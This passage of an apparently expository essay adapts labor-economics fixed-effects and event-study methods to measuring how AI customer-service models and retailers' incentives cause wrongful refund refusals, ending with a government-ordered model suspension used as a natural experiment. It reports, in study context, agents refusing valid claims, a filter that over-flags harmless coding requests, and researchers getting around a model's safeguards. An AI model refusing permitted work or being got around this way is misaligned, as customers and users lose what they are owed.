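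Without further assumptions, the comparisons can even contradict one another, as Kline points out for wages. Refusals might rise at firms that replace A with B and at firms that replace B with C, yet fall at firms that go straight from A to C, because three different kinds of firms made the three switches. Huang and colleagues suggest using only chains whose members are comparable. For refunds, that could mean comparing A with C only through switches by other furniture shops. Fewer chains would then remain, and some pairs of models would have none.

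### A flaw that every model shares

Even with perfect data, the equation determines only the sum of a model effect and a firm effect, not the level of either. An analyst has to fix the level of one effect by convention, which is called normalization. The second and third columns below give two sets of effects for the same three retailers.

| | Model A set to 0 | Model A set to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 |
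| Model B | 3 | 5 |
| Model C | 1 | 3 |
| North | 2 | 0 |
| South | 8 | 6 |
| East | 5 | 3 |

The second and third columns predict exactly the same refusals for every pairing. In the second, Model A appears faultless and North appears responsible for wrong refusals. In the third, all three models share a flaw that causes at least 2 wrong refusals per 100, and North contributes none. The data cannot show which column is right, so a model effect of zero does not mean that the model is harmless.

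The arbitrary zero also causes a problem when a data set has several unconnected parts, because each part needs its own zero. If an analyst sets Model A to zero in one part and Model D to zero in another, a ranking of South against East would depend entirely on those two choices.

To detect a flaw that all the models share, the analyst has to compare them with something that lacks it. Human staff could serve this purpose if the same people worked for several firms. Suppose an outside call center handles some of North's claims and wrongly refuses 1 in 100, while Model A wrongly refuses 2 in 100. Model A then wrongly refuses 1 more claim per 100 than the call center does, and adding the known differences between the models shows that B refuses 4 more and C refuses 2 more. The measure is still relative, but people are a more useful standard than another model that may have the same training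 and faults. The people and the models would have to receive similar claims, which rules out firms that send only the difficult cases to people.

### Why a firm effect is not an incentive effect

South's firm effect is 6 higher than North's. Even if South scores its agent on refunds avoided and North doesn't, that target may not explain the whole difference, because muddled order records would also raise the firm effect.

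Economists who study wages have the same difficulty. Kline writes that a firm's wage effect may reflect several things, including how productive the firm is, whether it has to pay extra for unpleasant conditions, and how easily it can monitor effort. *A Users' Guide* describes a similar case in medicine. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams followed patients who moved between regions to find out why some places use more health care than others, and found that both the patients and the places mattered. But the effect of a place could come from doctors' incentives or from the quality of its hospitals, and a government that changed how it paid doctors would affect only the incentives.

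Incentives can also show up in the wrong term. In the same imaginary labor market with nine workers, Abowd and colleagues had some firms pay a bonus to workers who passed a test. When they fitted their equation to the wages, the estimated effect of each worker at those firms depended partly on the abilities of the worker's colleagues. They warn that estimated worker and firm effects do not always have a direct economic meaning. A refund target that made only some models behave badly could distort the estimated model effects in the same way.

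One way to get from firm effects to incentives is to measure the incentives and add a second step:

$$\hat\phi_f = a + \gamma Z_f + u_f$$

Here $\hat\phi_f$ is the estimated firm effect, $Z_f$ is 1 if the firm scores refunds avoided and 0 if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ is the difference in average firm effect between the two groups. The constant $a$ is the average effect of firms without the target, and $u_f$ is everything else about the firm. If firms with refund targets also tend to keep worse records, $\gamma$ will include the effect of the records.

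The second step also makes results look more certain than they are, because errors in the firm effects are correlated. Suppose that North's figure of 5 with Model B was a lucky result, and that the normal figure is 6. B's effect is then 4 above A's instead of 3, and the estimated effects of South and East, measured from North's 2, each fall by 1. Because one error at North shifts both estimates, an analyst who treats South and East as independent evidence will be too confident. Kline found this problem in Italian wage data, where the usual standard errors for the link between a firm's size and its pay were far too small.

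A better way is to find a firm that changes its target but keeps its model. If East dropped its refund target and kept Model C, its wrong refusals might fall from 6 to 4 per 100. If the rate didn't change at firms that kept both their targets and their models, the target would account for East's 2 extra wrong refusals per 100. East's poor records would affect both figures equally, so they wouldn't affect the difference. In the equation, the target would be one of the controls in $X$, and its coefficient would be the incentive effect. But if East also improved its records that month, the improvement could explain some of the fall. East could rule this out by applying the target to a random half of its claims, provided that the agents handling the two halves didn't share instructions or memory.

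### Why too few switches exaggerate the differences

Many studies want to know how much models differ in general, and not only whether B is worse than A. The obvious approach is to estimate an effect for each model and calculate how widely the estimates spread. But this exaggerates the differences, because every estimate contains some error, and errors spread the estimates out further. For a single model effect $\mu$ with an unbiased estimate $\hat\mu$, the expected square is:

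$$E[\hat\mu^2] = \mu^2 + \text{Var}(\hat\mu)$$

The last term is the variance of the error, which is never negative, so it cannot cancel out. Suppose the models' true rates of wrong refusal have a standard deviation of 1.5 per 100, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. If the errors are independent, the estimates will have a standard deviation of 2.5, since 1.5² + 2² = 2.5². The models would seem to differ by two-thirds more than they do. If the models were all identical, the estimates would still have a standard deviation of 2.

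Economists call this limited mobility bias, because the errors are large when few people move between firms. Adding firms helps only if it also adds more switches for each model. *A Users' Guide* reports that in the five countries Bonhomme and colleagues studied, firm effects appeared to explain 12% to 24% of the variation in earnings before a correction for this bias, and 5% to 17% after it.

The errors also distort the apparent match between models and firms. When an error raises the estimate for a model, it tends to lower the estimates for the firms that use it, because the two must add up to the refusals the auditor counted. Firms with harsher targets will therefore seem to use milder models, even if firms chose their models at random. In three of the five countries, highly paid workers seemed to gather at low-paying firms. After correction, they gathered at high-paying firms in all five.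 An analyst who finds a similar pattern among AI models should check that it is not just noise.

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, developed a widely used correction. If the analyst knew how noisy each observation was, it would be easy to work out how much the noise adds to the spread and subtract it. The usual measure of noise is the gap between an observation and the equation's prediction for it. But the equation has already adjusted itself to fit that observation, so the gap is too small. Kline and colleagues therefore remove the observation, fit the equation to the rest, and predict the missing value. They estimate the noise in observation $i$ as:

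$$\hat\sigma_i^2 = y_i\,(y_i - \hat y_{-i})$$

where $\hat y_{-i}$ is the prediction made without observation $i$. Squaring the gap would seem more natural, but the gap also contains the error in the prediction, and squaring would count that as noise too. Multiplying by $y_i$ avoids this, because the error in the prediction comes from other observations and is unrelated to the noise in this one. The estimate for a single observation can be far off, or even negative, but the average over many is reliable. In the Veneto records, the correction reduced the standard deviation of firm effects from 18.9 to 15.5 log points (one log point is about 1% of pay).

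The correction works only if every effect can still be estimated after any single observation is removed. The refund example fails this test because removing North's first half-year leaves no data on Model A. Kline reports that 43% of connected firms in the Veneto data depended on a single move and had to be dropped, though dropping them seems to have barely changed the results because the firms were small.

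Refund rates drift from month to month, so an analyst should leave out a model's whole stay at a firm rather than one month at a time. Otherwise the neighboring months, which share the same drift, will predict the missing month too well, and the analyst will underestimate the noise. *A Users' Guide* also recommends deleting some of the moves at random and repeating the calculation. If the models seem to differ more as moves are deleted, part of the original spread was probably noise too.

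### Auditors as a closer parallel than managers

A manager usually runs one company at a time, so most managers in the studies of executives worked at only two firms. Thousands of firms may use a popular AI model in the same month. Audit partners, who sign off companies' accounts, are closer to this than managers are because they usually have several clients at once. Researchers have asked whether partners have styles that show up across all their clients.

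*Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning* (Bhat, Desai and colleagues, 2022) used confidential records that American banks file with the Federal Reserve. It followed 360 partners who audited 871 bank holding companies between 2006 and 2019. Partners had 3.8 of these clients on average and 14 at most. The outcome was the amount banks set aside for loans that might not be repaid, and setting that amount involves a good deal of judgment. The equation had an effect for each bank, year, audit firm and partner.

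Adding the partners raised adjusted R² by about 1.5% to 3.8%. Because F-tests can find styles where none exist, Bhat and colleagues also assigned partners to banks at random 1,000 times and compared the results. The real assignments did better than nearly all of the random ones, with p-values of 0.047 for the yearly provision and 0.072 for the total allowance. But when they looked only at 2010 to 2019, which leaves out the financial crisis, they found no sign of partner styles. They suggest that audit firms' standard procedures limit differences between partners in normal times, and that personal judgment matters more when past losses are a poor guide. If the same is true of AI models, their differences might show up mainly in claims that a firm's policy doesn't clearly cover.

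Studies in other countries have found stronger effects. *Do individual auditors affect audit quality?* (2013), which used Chinese data, reports sizable differences between individual auditors in both large and small audit firms. Cameran, Campa and Francis (2022) studied listed companies in Britain and found that the partner mattered more than the audit firm or the local office.

In *Audit partner style and financial statement comparability*, Frost, He and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of American companies in the same industry and year to test whether two companies with the same audit partner had more similar accounts. Their main measure was abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from unusual accounting judgments. Among clients of the four largest audit firms, sharing a partner reduced the average difference between two companies by 12.59%, compared with 4.4% for sharing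 only an office. When two companies with different partners both moved to the same one, their accounts became more alike. An analyst could do the same with AI models by checking whether two retailers begin to refuse the same kinds of claims after they adopt the same model. This would show that the model matters, but not whether it made either retailer better or worse.

A method from auditing research could also help with scaffolds. An audit partner works within an audit firm that has its own procedures, and Bhat and colleagues gave the audit firm a separate effect. Many retailers buy their agents from a supplier that builds the scaffold. An analyst could similarly add a supplier effect, which would remove part of the scaffold's influence from the retailer's firm effect. This would require some suppliers to offer several models and some models to reach retailers through several suppliers.

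Drift is less of a problem for a model with many clients. Suppose firms' refund rates drift independently around their normal levels, each with a standard deviation of 4 per 100. For a manager seen at two firms, the average drift has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which could easily be mistaken for a style. For a model at 400 firms, it is 0.2. A wave of fraud that hit all the firms at once would not average out, but the time effect would remove it if it hit users of other models equally.

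The firm effects benefit less. Each retailer may use only two or three models and have only a few audits, so the estimate of its effect stays noisy however many other retailers use the same models. A comparison that doesn't correct for this noise could find that firms differ far more than models do, and lead a regulator to blame incentives for differences that are partly noise.

A firm can also use several models at the same time, which gives the analyst something that studies of executives lack. *A Users' Guide* describes a similar case in banking, where Amiti and Weinstein studied companies that borrow from several banks at once. Because each side had several partners in the same period, they could let the effects of both banks and companies change over time. For a retailer that runs two models side by side, the equation can have a separate firm effect for every month:

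$$y_{fmt} = \mu_m + \phi_{ft} + \varepsilon_{fmt}$$

Each observation is now one model at one firm in one month. If South changes its refund target in the week that it starts using Model C, we can't separate the effects of the two changes by comparing the months before and after. But if South keeps Model B on half of its claims, both models work under the new target, and any difference between them must come from something other than the target. South would have to divide the claims at random, because if it sent the hardest cases to the better model, that model would look worse than it is.

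## Which firms choose which models

An analyst's work would be much easier if a retailer divided its claims at random between two models, but most firms don't seriously use more than one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how firms used language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud up to mid-2025. In any given month, more than half of the firms used a single model. Most of the others put over 90% of their use on one model, which the economists take as a sign that these firms were only trying out the rest. So most of the evidence has to come from firms that switch models, and they usually choose when to switch and to which model.

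### What exogenous mobility requires

The estimates are safe if firms' choices meet the condition of exogenous mobility. Written out for AI models, it is:

$$E[\varepsilon_{ft} \mid m(f,1), \dots, m(f,T),\ \phi_f,\ X_f] = 0 \quad \text{for every period } t$$

Here $\varepsilon_{ft}$ is the remainder in the equation for refusals, $m(f,1), \dots, m(f,T)$ lists the models that firm $f$ used in every period, and $X_f$ contains the firm's measured characteristics in all periods. Knowing every model that North had used, and when, would not help predict whether its wrong refusals in March were above or below the equation's prediction.

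The condition allows lasting sorting of firms across models. Strict firms may always prefer cautious models, and South may pick the mildest model every year because its managers know their targets are harsh. This does not bias the estimates, because the equation compares South with itself. Firms may even move toward milder models over time, just as workers move toward firms that pay more.

What the condition forbids is a switch that coincides with some other shock to the firm's conduct. North's wrong refusals rose from 2 to 5 per 100 when it replaced Model A with Model B. Suppose that North also introduced a refund target in the month of the switch, and that the target alone added 2. The change at North is then:

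$$\underbrace{3}_{\text{observed change}} = \underbrace{1}_{\mu_B - \mu_A} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{change in } \varepsilon}$$

B's true effect is 1 above A's, not 3. The mistake also affects the estimates for models and firms that had nothing to do with North's target, because only North links Model A to the other models. The table sets Model A to zero and assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changed when South switched from B to C.

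| | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 3 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | −1 |
| South | 8 | 10 |
| East | 5 | 7 |

Model C looked slightly worse than Model A but is slightly better, even though North never used Model C. An analyst who knew about the target could control for it. But if every firm that adopted Model B introduced a target in the same month, the analyst could not tell how much of the 3 came from the model and how much from the target.

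Kline breaks the condition into smaller ones that are easier to judge. The main one is parallel trends, which means that if the firms that replaced A with B had kept A, their refusals would on average have changed only as much as other firms' did. The old model must also have no effect after it is replaced, which is doubtful when engineers keep instructions they wrote for A and run B on them for the first few months. And the effect of replacing A with B must not depend on the date. If these conditions hold, the average change after the switch is the effect of the replacement at the firms that made it. That effect applies to other firms only if firms did not choose models according to how well each would work for them in particular.

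### New models that arrive with new plans

A new head of customer service at North might arrive with a plan to cut costs, buy a faster model and set a refund target, all in the same month.

A firm that starts paying for AI may be changing in other ways at the same time. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, combined workforce records for 21,559 American firms with payment data from Ramp, a company that processes corporate card and bill payments. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI vendors for three months in a row. Just before adopting, the median adopter had 47 employees, compared with 27 at firms that never adopted. Engineers made up an average of 27% of staff at adopters and 19% at non-adopters. The median adopter had grown by 6.0% over the previous year, and the median non-adopter by 1.6%.

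The firms that spent the most per employee were smaller than those that never adopted AI, averaging 27 employees against 104, but they were growing fastest, at 8.9%. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives, likewise found that AI use was most common among younger and more productive firms.

Both studies look at whether a firm uses AI, not which model it picks, so they can't show whether strict firms prefer cautious models. The difference in growth is still a concern, because the firm effect would account for adopters being larger but not for their growing faster. A fast-growing retailer is hiring new staff, adding products and receiving more claims from first-time customers, and any of these could change its refusal rate in the months around a switch of models.

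Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared adopters mainly with firms that would adopt later, rather than with firms that never did, and used the later group only for the months before it adopted. Before adoption, headcount in the two groups moved closely together. An analyst of refunds could likewise compare retailers that replaced Model A with Model B in March with retailers that made the same switch in September, ending the comparison in August. Both groups eventually wanted Model B, so they probably have more in common with each other than with a retailer that never did. The March group may still have had a reason to switch earlier.

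### Switching after a bad spell

A firm may also switch models because something has just gone wrong. Suppose East normally refuses 6 valid claims in 100 with Model C. For one quarter, a fault in its delivery records raises the figure to 11, and a newspaper reports it. East replaces C with a new model, D. Around the same time, somebody repairs the records, and the rate returns to 6. Model D now appears to refuse 5 fewer valid claims in 100 than C, although the two models are equally good. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anybody does in between.

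Something like this seems to happen with shop managers. In *Managers and Productivity in Retail*, Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2023) followed managers who moved between stores within each of two large chains, one American and one British. Each chain set its prices and management practices centrally, so company policy was less likely to explain differences between managers' stores than in studies of chief executives. At the British chain, a store's sales fell steadily in the months before its manager left and recovered soon after a replacement arrived. Yet judging by their estimated effects, the replacements were on average no better than the managers who had left, so some of those stores would probably have recovered anyway.

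The American chain showed no such dip in sales, but its managers' earnings fell by almost 30% a couple of months before they left. If what happens before a change of manager can differ this much between two retailers, an analyst shouldn't assume that all firms switch AI models for the same reason.

When a company rotates managers routinely, bad results are less likely to be the reason for a move. In *What Do Good Managers Do and What Do They Leave Behind?*, Tamayo, Howell and colleagues (2026) used a Colombian retailer's rotation policy to estimate how much each manager contributed, and found that good managers raised sales by 12%.

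### Learning only from the pairings that failed

At both chains that Metcalfe and colleagues studied, good managers tended to work in weak stores. The companies may have sent their best managers where they needed them most, or may not have known who their best managers were. The economists also describe a bias that could produce this pattern by itself, and they believe nobody had pointed it out before.

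A company may sensibly leave a manager in place as long as the store does well enough, and move the manager if it doesn't. Studies that rely on managers who move then get most of their evidence from manager-store pairings that failed.

In a hypothetical refund example, half of all firms are mild and add 2 wrong refusals per 100 claims, and half are harsh and add 8. Half of all models are mild and add none, and half are harsh and add 6. Firms pick their models at random and, under the rule, switch if they wrongly refuse more than 5 claims in 100. A mild firm with a mild model has a rate of 2 and keeps it. The other three pairings have rates of 8, 8 and 14, so those firms switch. Among the firms that switch, every mild firm had a harsh model, but only half of the harsh firms did. The correlation between firm effects and model effects in this group is −0.5, so harsh firms appear to seek out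 mild models even though all firms picked at random.

A larger sample would not fix this problem, because it would contain the same kinds of failed pairings. Limited mobility bias also makes the correlation too low, but it shrinks as the number of switches grows.

The rule distorts the apparent match between models and firms, but it doesn't necessarily distort the difference between two models. If firms reacted only to their normal rate of refusals, exogenous mobility would still hold. But real firms react to last quarter's figure, which includes bad luck, so the problem of East's faulty records recurs.

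A retailer that never switches AI models can stay in the analysis if other firms connect its model to the rest, whereas a store whose only manager works nowhere else drops out. To avoid the bias, an analyst studying whether harsh firms use mild models should therefore include firms that were satisfied and didn't switch, as well as those that switched.

### Tasks, vendors and upgrades

Firms also choose models for particular jobs. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every kind of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while much weaker ones dominated translation and role-play. A retailer might similarly give simple claims to a cheap model and disputed ones to a better model. If that division never changes, the analyst can treat simple and disputed claims as coming from two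 separate firms. But if South gives its disputed claims to Model C on the day it adopts the model, C will look worse than it is.

Vendors influence the choice too. In the period Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon's and Google's clouds offered Anthropic's models, and Microsoft's offered OpenAI's. A retailer that already kept its data in one of these clouds had a reason to choose a model offered there. Such a tie is harmless, and even useful, because it has little to do with refunds. Vendor influence would be harmful if the vendor's engineers rewrote the agent's instructions as part of the deal, or if its salespeople offered discounts mainly to firms that were about to automate more of their customer service.

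The switches that follow a model release may be less informative than their number suggests. On OpenRouter, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took most of their use from older versions of Sonnet and very little from rivals. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately taking use from other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a report on a workshop where Fradkin presented this work, adds that older models often kept their users even though switching on OpenRouter is very easy. Testing a new model may take more work than it seems to, or users may have built their applications around the old one.

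These data measure how much text each model processed, so they can't show which firms switched or why. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly app developers, many of them at young companies. But if retailers behave similarly, an analyst will find many switches between versions of a model and few between AI developers. Firms that start using AI with the new model don't help, because they have no earlier model to compare it with.

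Upgrades to a developer's newer model are more reliable evidence than switches between developers. The developer sets an upgrade's release date, which has nothing to do with one retailer's refund policy. A retailer that leaves its developer altogether probably has a bigger reason, such as a new strategy or a scandal. A regulator who wants to compare two developers' models may therefore have to rely on the switches most likely to violate exogenous mobility.

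### Checking the months before a switch

Some of these problems leave traces before the switch. To look for them, an analyst can estimate an event study:

$$y_{ft} = \phi_f + \tau_t + \sum_{k \geq -6} \beta_k D^k_{ft} + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

$D^k_{ft}$ is 1 if period $t$ is $k$ months after firm $f$'s switch and 0 otherwise, with negative $k$ for months before the switch. Each $\beta_k$ is the difference between the switching firms' refusal rate in month $k$ and their rate seven or more months before the switch, adjusted for changes at firms that didn't switch. Metcalfe and colleagues used the same baseline for their stores. Under exogenous mobility, $\beta_{-6}$ to $\beta_{-1}$ should all be close to zero.

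East would fail this check. Its coefficients would rise to 5 in the last three months before the switch and fall back to zero afterwards. The zeros would be correct, because East's refusals with Model D are no different from its normal refusals with Model C. The 5-point improvement appears only if the analyst compares Model D with the bad quarter.

Results are often less clear. Kharazian and colleagues tested whether their estimates for eleven months before adoption differed from zero at the 5% level. None did for firms that spent little on AI per employee. Three did for the heaviest spenders, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance on average. Neighboring months are not independent, so three may not mean much. But the paper's main finding, that headcount rose by about 10% after adoption, comes entirely from the heaviest spenders.

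North would pass this test because its refusals were steady until the month it introduced both Model B and the target, and then they jumped. Steady refusals before the switch are good evidence against slow trends and bad spells, but they can't rule out a second change made at the same time.

Labor economists disagree about how much such checks should reassure us. The best-known check is in Card, Heining and Kline's 2013 study of German wages, whose graphs show that workers who moved to high-paying firms had not been getting faster raises beforehand. On that basis, Kline considers parallel trends a reasonable approximation. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* is more cautious. It says such checks may not settle the matter and cites its three authors' finding that exogenous mobility failed in Swedish data, although the additive model still described the spread of wages reasonably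 well.

### Comparing switches in both directions

Card, Heining and Kline described a second check. If wages are the sum of a worker effect and a firm effect, the average raise for workers who move from one firm to another should equal the average cut for workers who move the other way. For AI models, firms that replace model A with model B and firms that replace B with A should see equal and opposite changes, after the analyst removes the trend common to all firms.

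The check works because many kinds of selection push both changes in the same direction. Let $\eta_{fm}$ be the number of extra wrong refusals that model $m$ produces at firm $f$ because the two suit each other badly. The average changes are:

$$A \to B: \quad (\mu_B - \mu_A) + E[\eta_{fB} - \eta_{fA} \mid A \to B]$$

$$B \to A: \quad (\mu_A - \mu_B) + E[\eta_{fA} - \eta_{fB} \mid B \to A]$$

If firms move to whichever model wrongly refuses fewer claims in their own business, the last term is negative in both lines. If they want to avoid paying refunds by any means, it could be positive in both.

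The table shows what an analyst would see for several reasons for switching. In every row, B's true effect is 1 above A's.

| Why firms switch | Change from A to B | Change from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons unrelated to conduct | +1 | −1 |
| A bad spell, 4 above normal | −3 | −5 |
| The new model suits the firm, saving 2 | −1 | −3 |
| A new plan, always with a target that adds 2 | +3 | +1 |
| A new plan that adds the target with B and drops it with A | +3 | −3 |

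The changes in the second, third and fourth rows are not equal and opposite, so the check gives a warning. It doesn't identify the cause, because a bad spell and a good match both make refusals fall whichever way the switch goes, but the months before the switch may help tell them apart. In these rows, subtracting the second change from the first and halving the result still gives the correct answer of 1, because the disturbance is the same size both ways and cancels out.

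The last row passes the test perfectly and gives an answer of 3. Firms that want to save money adopt Model B and a refund target together, while firms that want to repair their reputation adopt Model A and drop the target. Firms could plausibly behave this way, and the refusal figures would not reveal it. The analyst would need records of when each firm changed its target.

The restriction holds fairly well in wage data. Loops of moves between firms can contradict the additive equation. The shortest is a move from A to B and back, and Kline tested loops of every length in the Italian records. Where at least two people had made the same move between firms, the equation accounted for about 84% of the variation in average wage changes, after adjusting for noise. The share fell to just over 70% when Kline included moves that only one person had made.

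Metcalfe and colleagues found a similar symmetry among shop managers. Productivity rose when a manager from the top half replaced one from the bottom half and fell when the reverse happened, and both changes lasted. However, like Schoar and colleagues in their study of market risk, they had ranked the managers by effects estimated from the same data. Card, Heining and Kline avoided this problem by ranking each employer by the wages of a worker's coworkers. Similarly, an analyst of AI models could rank each model by its refusals at firms other than the one being studied.

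The symmetry test may be hard to run on the most common switches, which are from an old version of a model to a new one. Few firms have a reason to go back, and they can't once the developer has withdrawn the old version. The test is more practical for rival models sold at the same time, if enough firms have switched in each direction.

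## Switches that firms did not choose

An analyst can learn the most from a switch that the firm did not choose. If a government or an AI developer withdraws a model, every retailer using it has to switch on the same day, including those where nothing else has changed, so the timing does not depend on any one retailer's conduct. The retailer may still choose the replacement, as a board does when its chief executive dies.

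### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a government withdraws Model B on June 1, and all the retailers that used it move to Model A. The table shows average wrong refusals per 100 valid claims.

| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers that used Model B until the withdrawal | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Retailers that used Model A all along | 5 | 7 | +2 |

The first group improved by only 1, but June was a bad month for everyone because of a wave of fraud. The second group is the control group, and its rate rose by 2. If the first group had kept Model B, its rate would presumably have risen by 2 as well, from 9 to 11. It was 8, so replacing B with A prevented 3 wrong refusals per 100. As a regression, this difference-in-differences calculation is:

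$$y_{ft} = \phi_f + \tau_t + \delta\,(B_f \times After_t) + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

$B_f$ is 1 for retailers that used Model B until the withdrawal and 0 for the control group. $After_t$ is 1 from June onward and 0 before. The firm effects $\phi_f$ account for the first group's higher starting level, and the time effect $\tau_t$ accounts for the fraud. The remaining difference, $\delta$, is −3.

The event study used earlier to check the months before a switch replaces $\delta$ with one coefficient per month, so it can also show whether the effect lasts. Economists number the months relative to the switch and call this "event time", so May is month −1 and June is month 0.

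The word "presumably" above marks the parallel-trends assumption, which can fail even when a government picks the date. If the retailers that used B mostly sold electronics, and the fraudsters mostly claimed for electronics, those retailers' rate of wrong refusals might have risen by 4 instead of 2 without the switch. Replacing B would then have prevented 5 wrong refusals.

### The suspension of Fable 5

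On June 9, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either one without a license. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

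The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1. None of these dates depended on how ordinary customers were using the models. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

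*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to test whether a model with better benchmark scores helps programmers finish more work. Most people who lost Fable 5 switched to Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%.

The data came from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share code. Programmers propose a change in a "pull request", and the change joins the project when somebody merges it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model it used. Hua's main outcome was the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days.

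Hua compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and, as far as the data showed, never used Fable 5. The study had four phases:

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 users' pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | May 26 to June 9 | none |
| Available | June 9 to 12 | 82.3% |
| Suspended | June 15 to 30 | 0.9% |
| Restored | July 2 to 15 | 26.9% |

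Hua left out the days right after each change, because those pull requests could contain code written with the previous model. The regression was:

$$M_{dt} = \phi_d + \tau_t + \beta_0\,Before_{dt} + \beta_1\,Available_{dt} + \beta_2\,Restored_{dt} + \varepsilon_{dt}$$

$M_{dt}$ is 1 if developer $d$ opened a pull request on day $t$ that was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The constants $\phi_d$ and $\tau_t$ are developer and day effects, like the firm and time effects for retailers. The next three terms mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests in each of the four phases except the suspension, so each $\beta$ compares one phase with the suspension, after subtracting the change among developers in the control group.

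The main estimate is the average of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. To produce a false effect, another influence would have to act only on Fable 5 users, begin around June 12 and end around July 1. Other influences could much more easily bias a single before-and-after comparison.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. A gain of much more than 4 points is unlikely, but the data are consistent with a small gain, no gain or a small loss. Hua repeated the analysis with other weightings and definitions and got estimates between −0.1 and +3.7, only one of which was statistically significant.

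Developers with access to Fable 5 used it for only some of their pull requests. On average, its share of pull requests was 54 points higher in the two phases with access than during the suspension. Hua divided the estimate by 0.54 to get the effect on a pull request that used Fable 5, which was 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0). This calculation assumes that access made no difference to the other pull requests.

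The coefficient $\beta_0$ is a placebo test, since nobody had Fable 5 before the release or during the suspension, so it should be close to zero. The estimate was −2.6 (−6.2 to +1.1). The interval includes zero, but the estimate is almost twice the size of the main result, so ordinary drift could hide an effect of one or two points or be mistaken for one.

### Eight upgrades that developers chose

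Hua also studied eight upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families between February and September 2026, comparing each developer's pull requests in the week before a release with those in the week after. These developers chose to upgrade, so Hua treats the results only as associations. The main analysis pooled five upgrades, with 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). In upgrades where both models had benchmark scores, the new model had scored 5 to 18 points higher.

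This estimate is more precise than the one from the suspension, but more prone to bias. From April 16 to 20, a fault in Claude Code affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, just as developers were moving from one to the other. Comparing the two weeks would attribute some of the fault's effect to the new model. The developers' work also changed. They opened 64.3% of their pull requests in their own projects before upgrading and 74.5% afterwards.

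Hua adjusted for shared changes by subtracting the change among developers who kept using a different Claude model, which gave an estimate of −1.1 (−3.1 to +0.9). For three of the upgrades, this comparison group had only 17 to 27 developers.

### Could the same design detect misconduct?

The biggest obstacle is the outcome measure, which is whether a pull request was merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied. A retailer that scores its agent on refunds avoided might be just as satisfied with one that refuses valid claims, and only an outside audit would reveal the harm. Developers were also already merging more than nine in ten pull requests, so a better model had little room to raise the rate.

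Misconduct may also be rare. Hua checked whether developers later reversed the changes they had merged and found 17 cases among 5,878 pull requests, too few to compare the models. An audit of refunds would have the same problem. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 5 and 6 wrong refusals per 100 valid claims, an auditor would need roughly 8,000 valid claims from before the switch and another 8,000 from after it. That assumes the claims are independent and leaves out the noise that a control group would add.

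Three days is also very little time to get used to a model. A retailer that had used Fable 5 for a year would have written its instructions around the model's behavior, so losing it would change much more than which model the retailer used. Hua's developers were early adopters who credited Claude in 16.5% of all their pull requests during those three days, but in 6.7% during the suspension, the same share as before the release. The suspension may therefore have changed which work the study covered, as well as which model did it. When Hua used all the developers' pull requests, including those that named no model, the estimate was +0.5 (−2.3 to +3.3). A study of refunds would face the same problem if retailers gave difficult claims to human staff while their usual model was offline.

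The fallback involves two models from the same developer, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which may share flaws that a comparison between them would miss. To compare developers, the analyst would need customers who moved to a competitor.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so in the last phase Opus did some of the work that developers had asked Fable to do. Whether the restored version counts as the same model is a separate question. Until July 7, many subscribers could also use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, so they may have saved the model for particular tasks.

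One advantage of the short suspension is that few retailers would redesign their targets for a 19-day interruption. If retailers' refusals changed when the model was suspended and changed back when it was restored, the retailers' incentives would be an unlikely explanation.

### The order to stop using Anthropic

An earlier government order was broader, covering all of Anthropic's products. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Hegseth set the six-month deadline for moving to another provider in a post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

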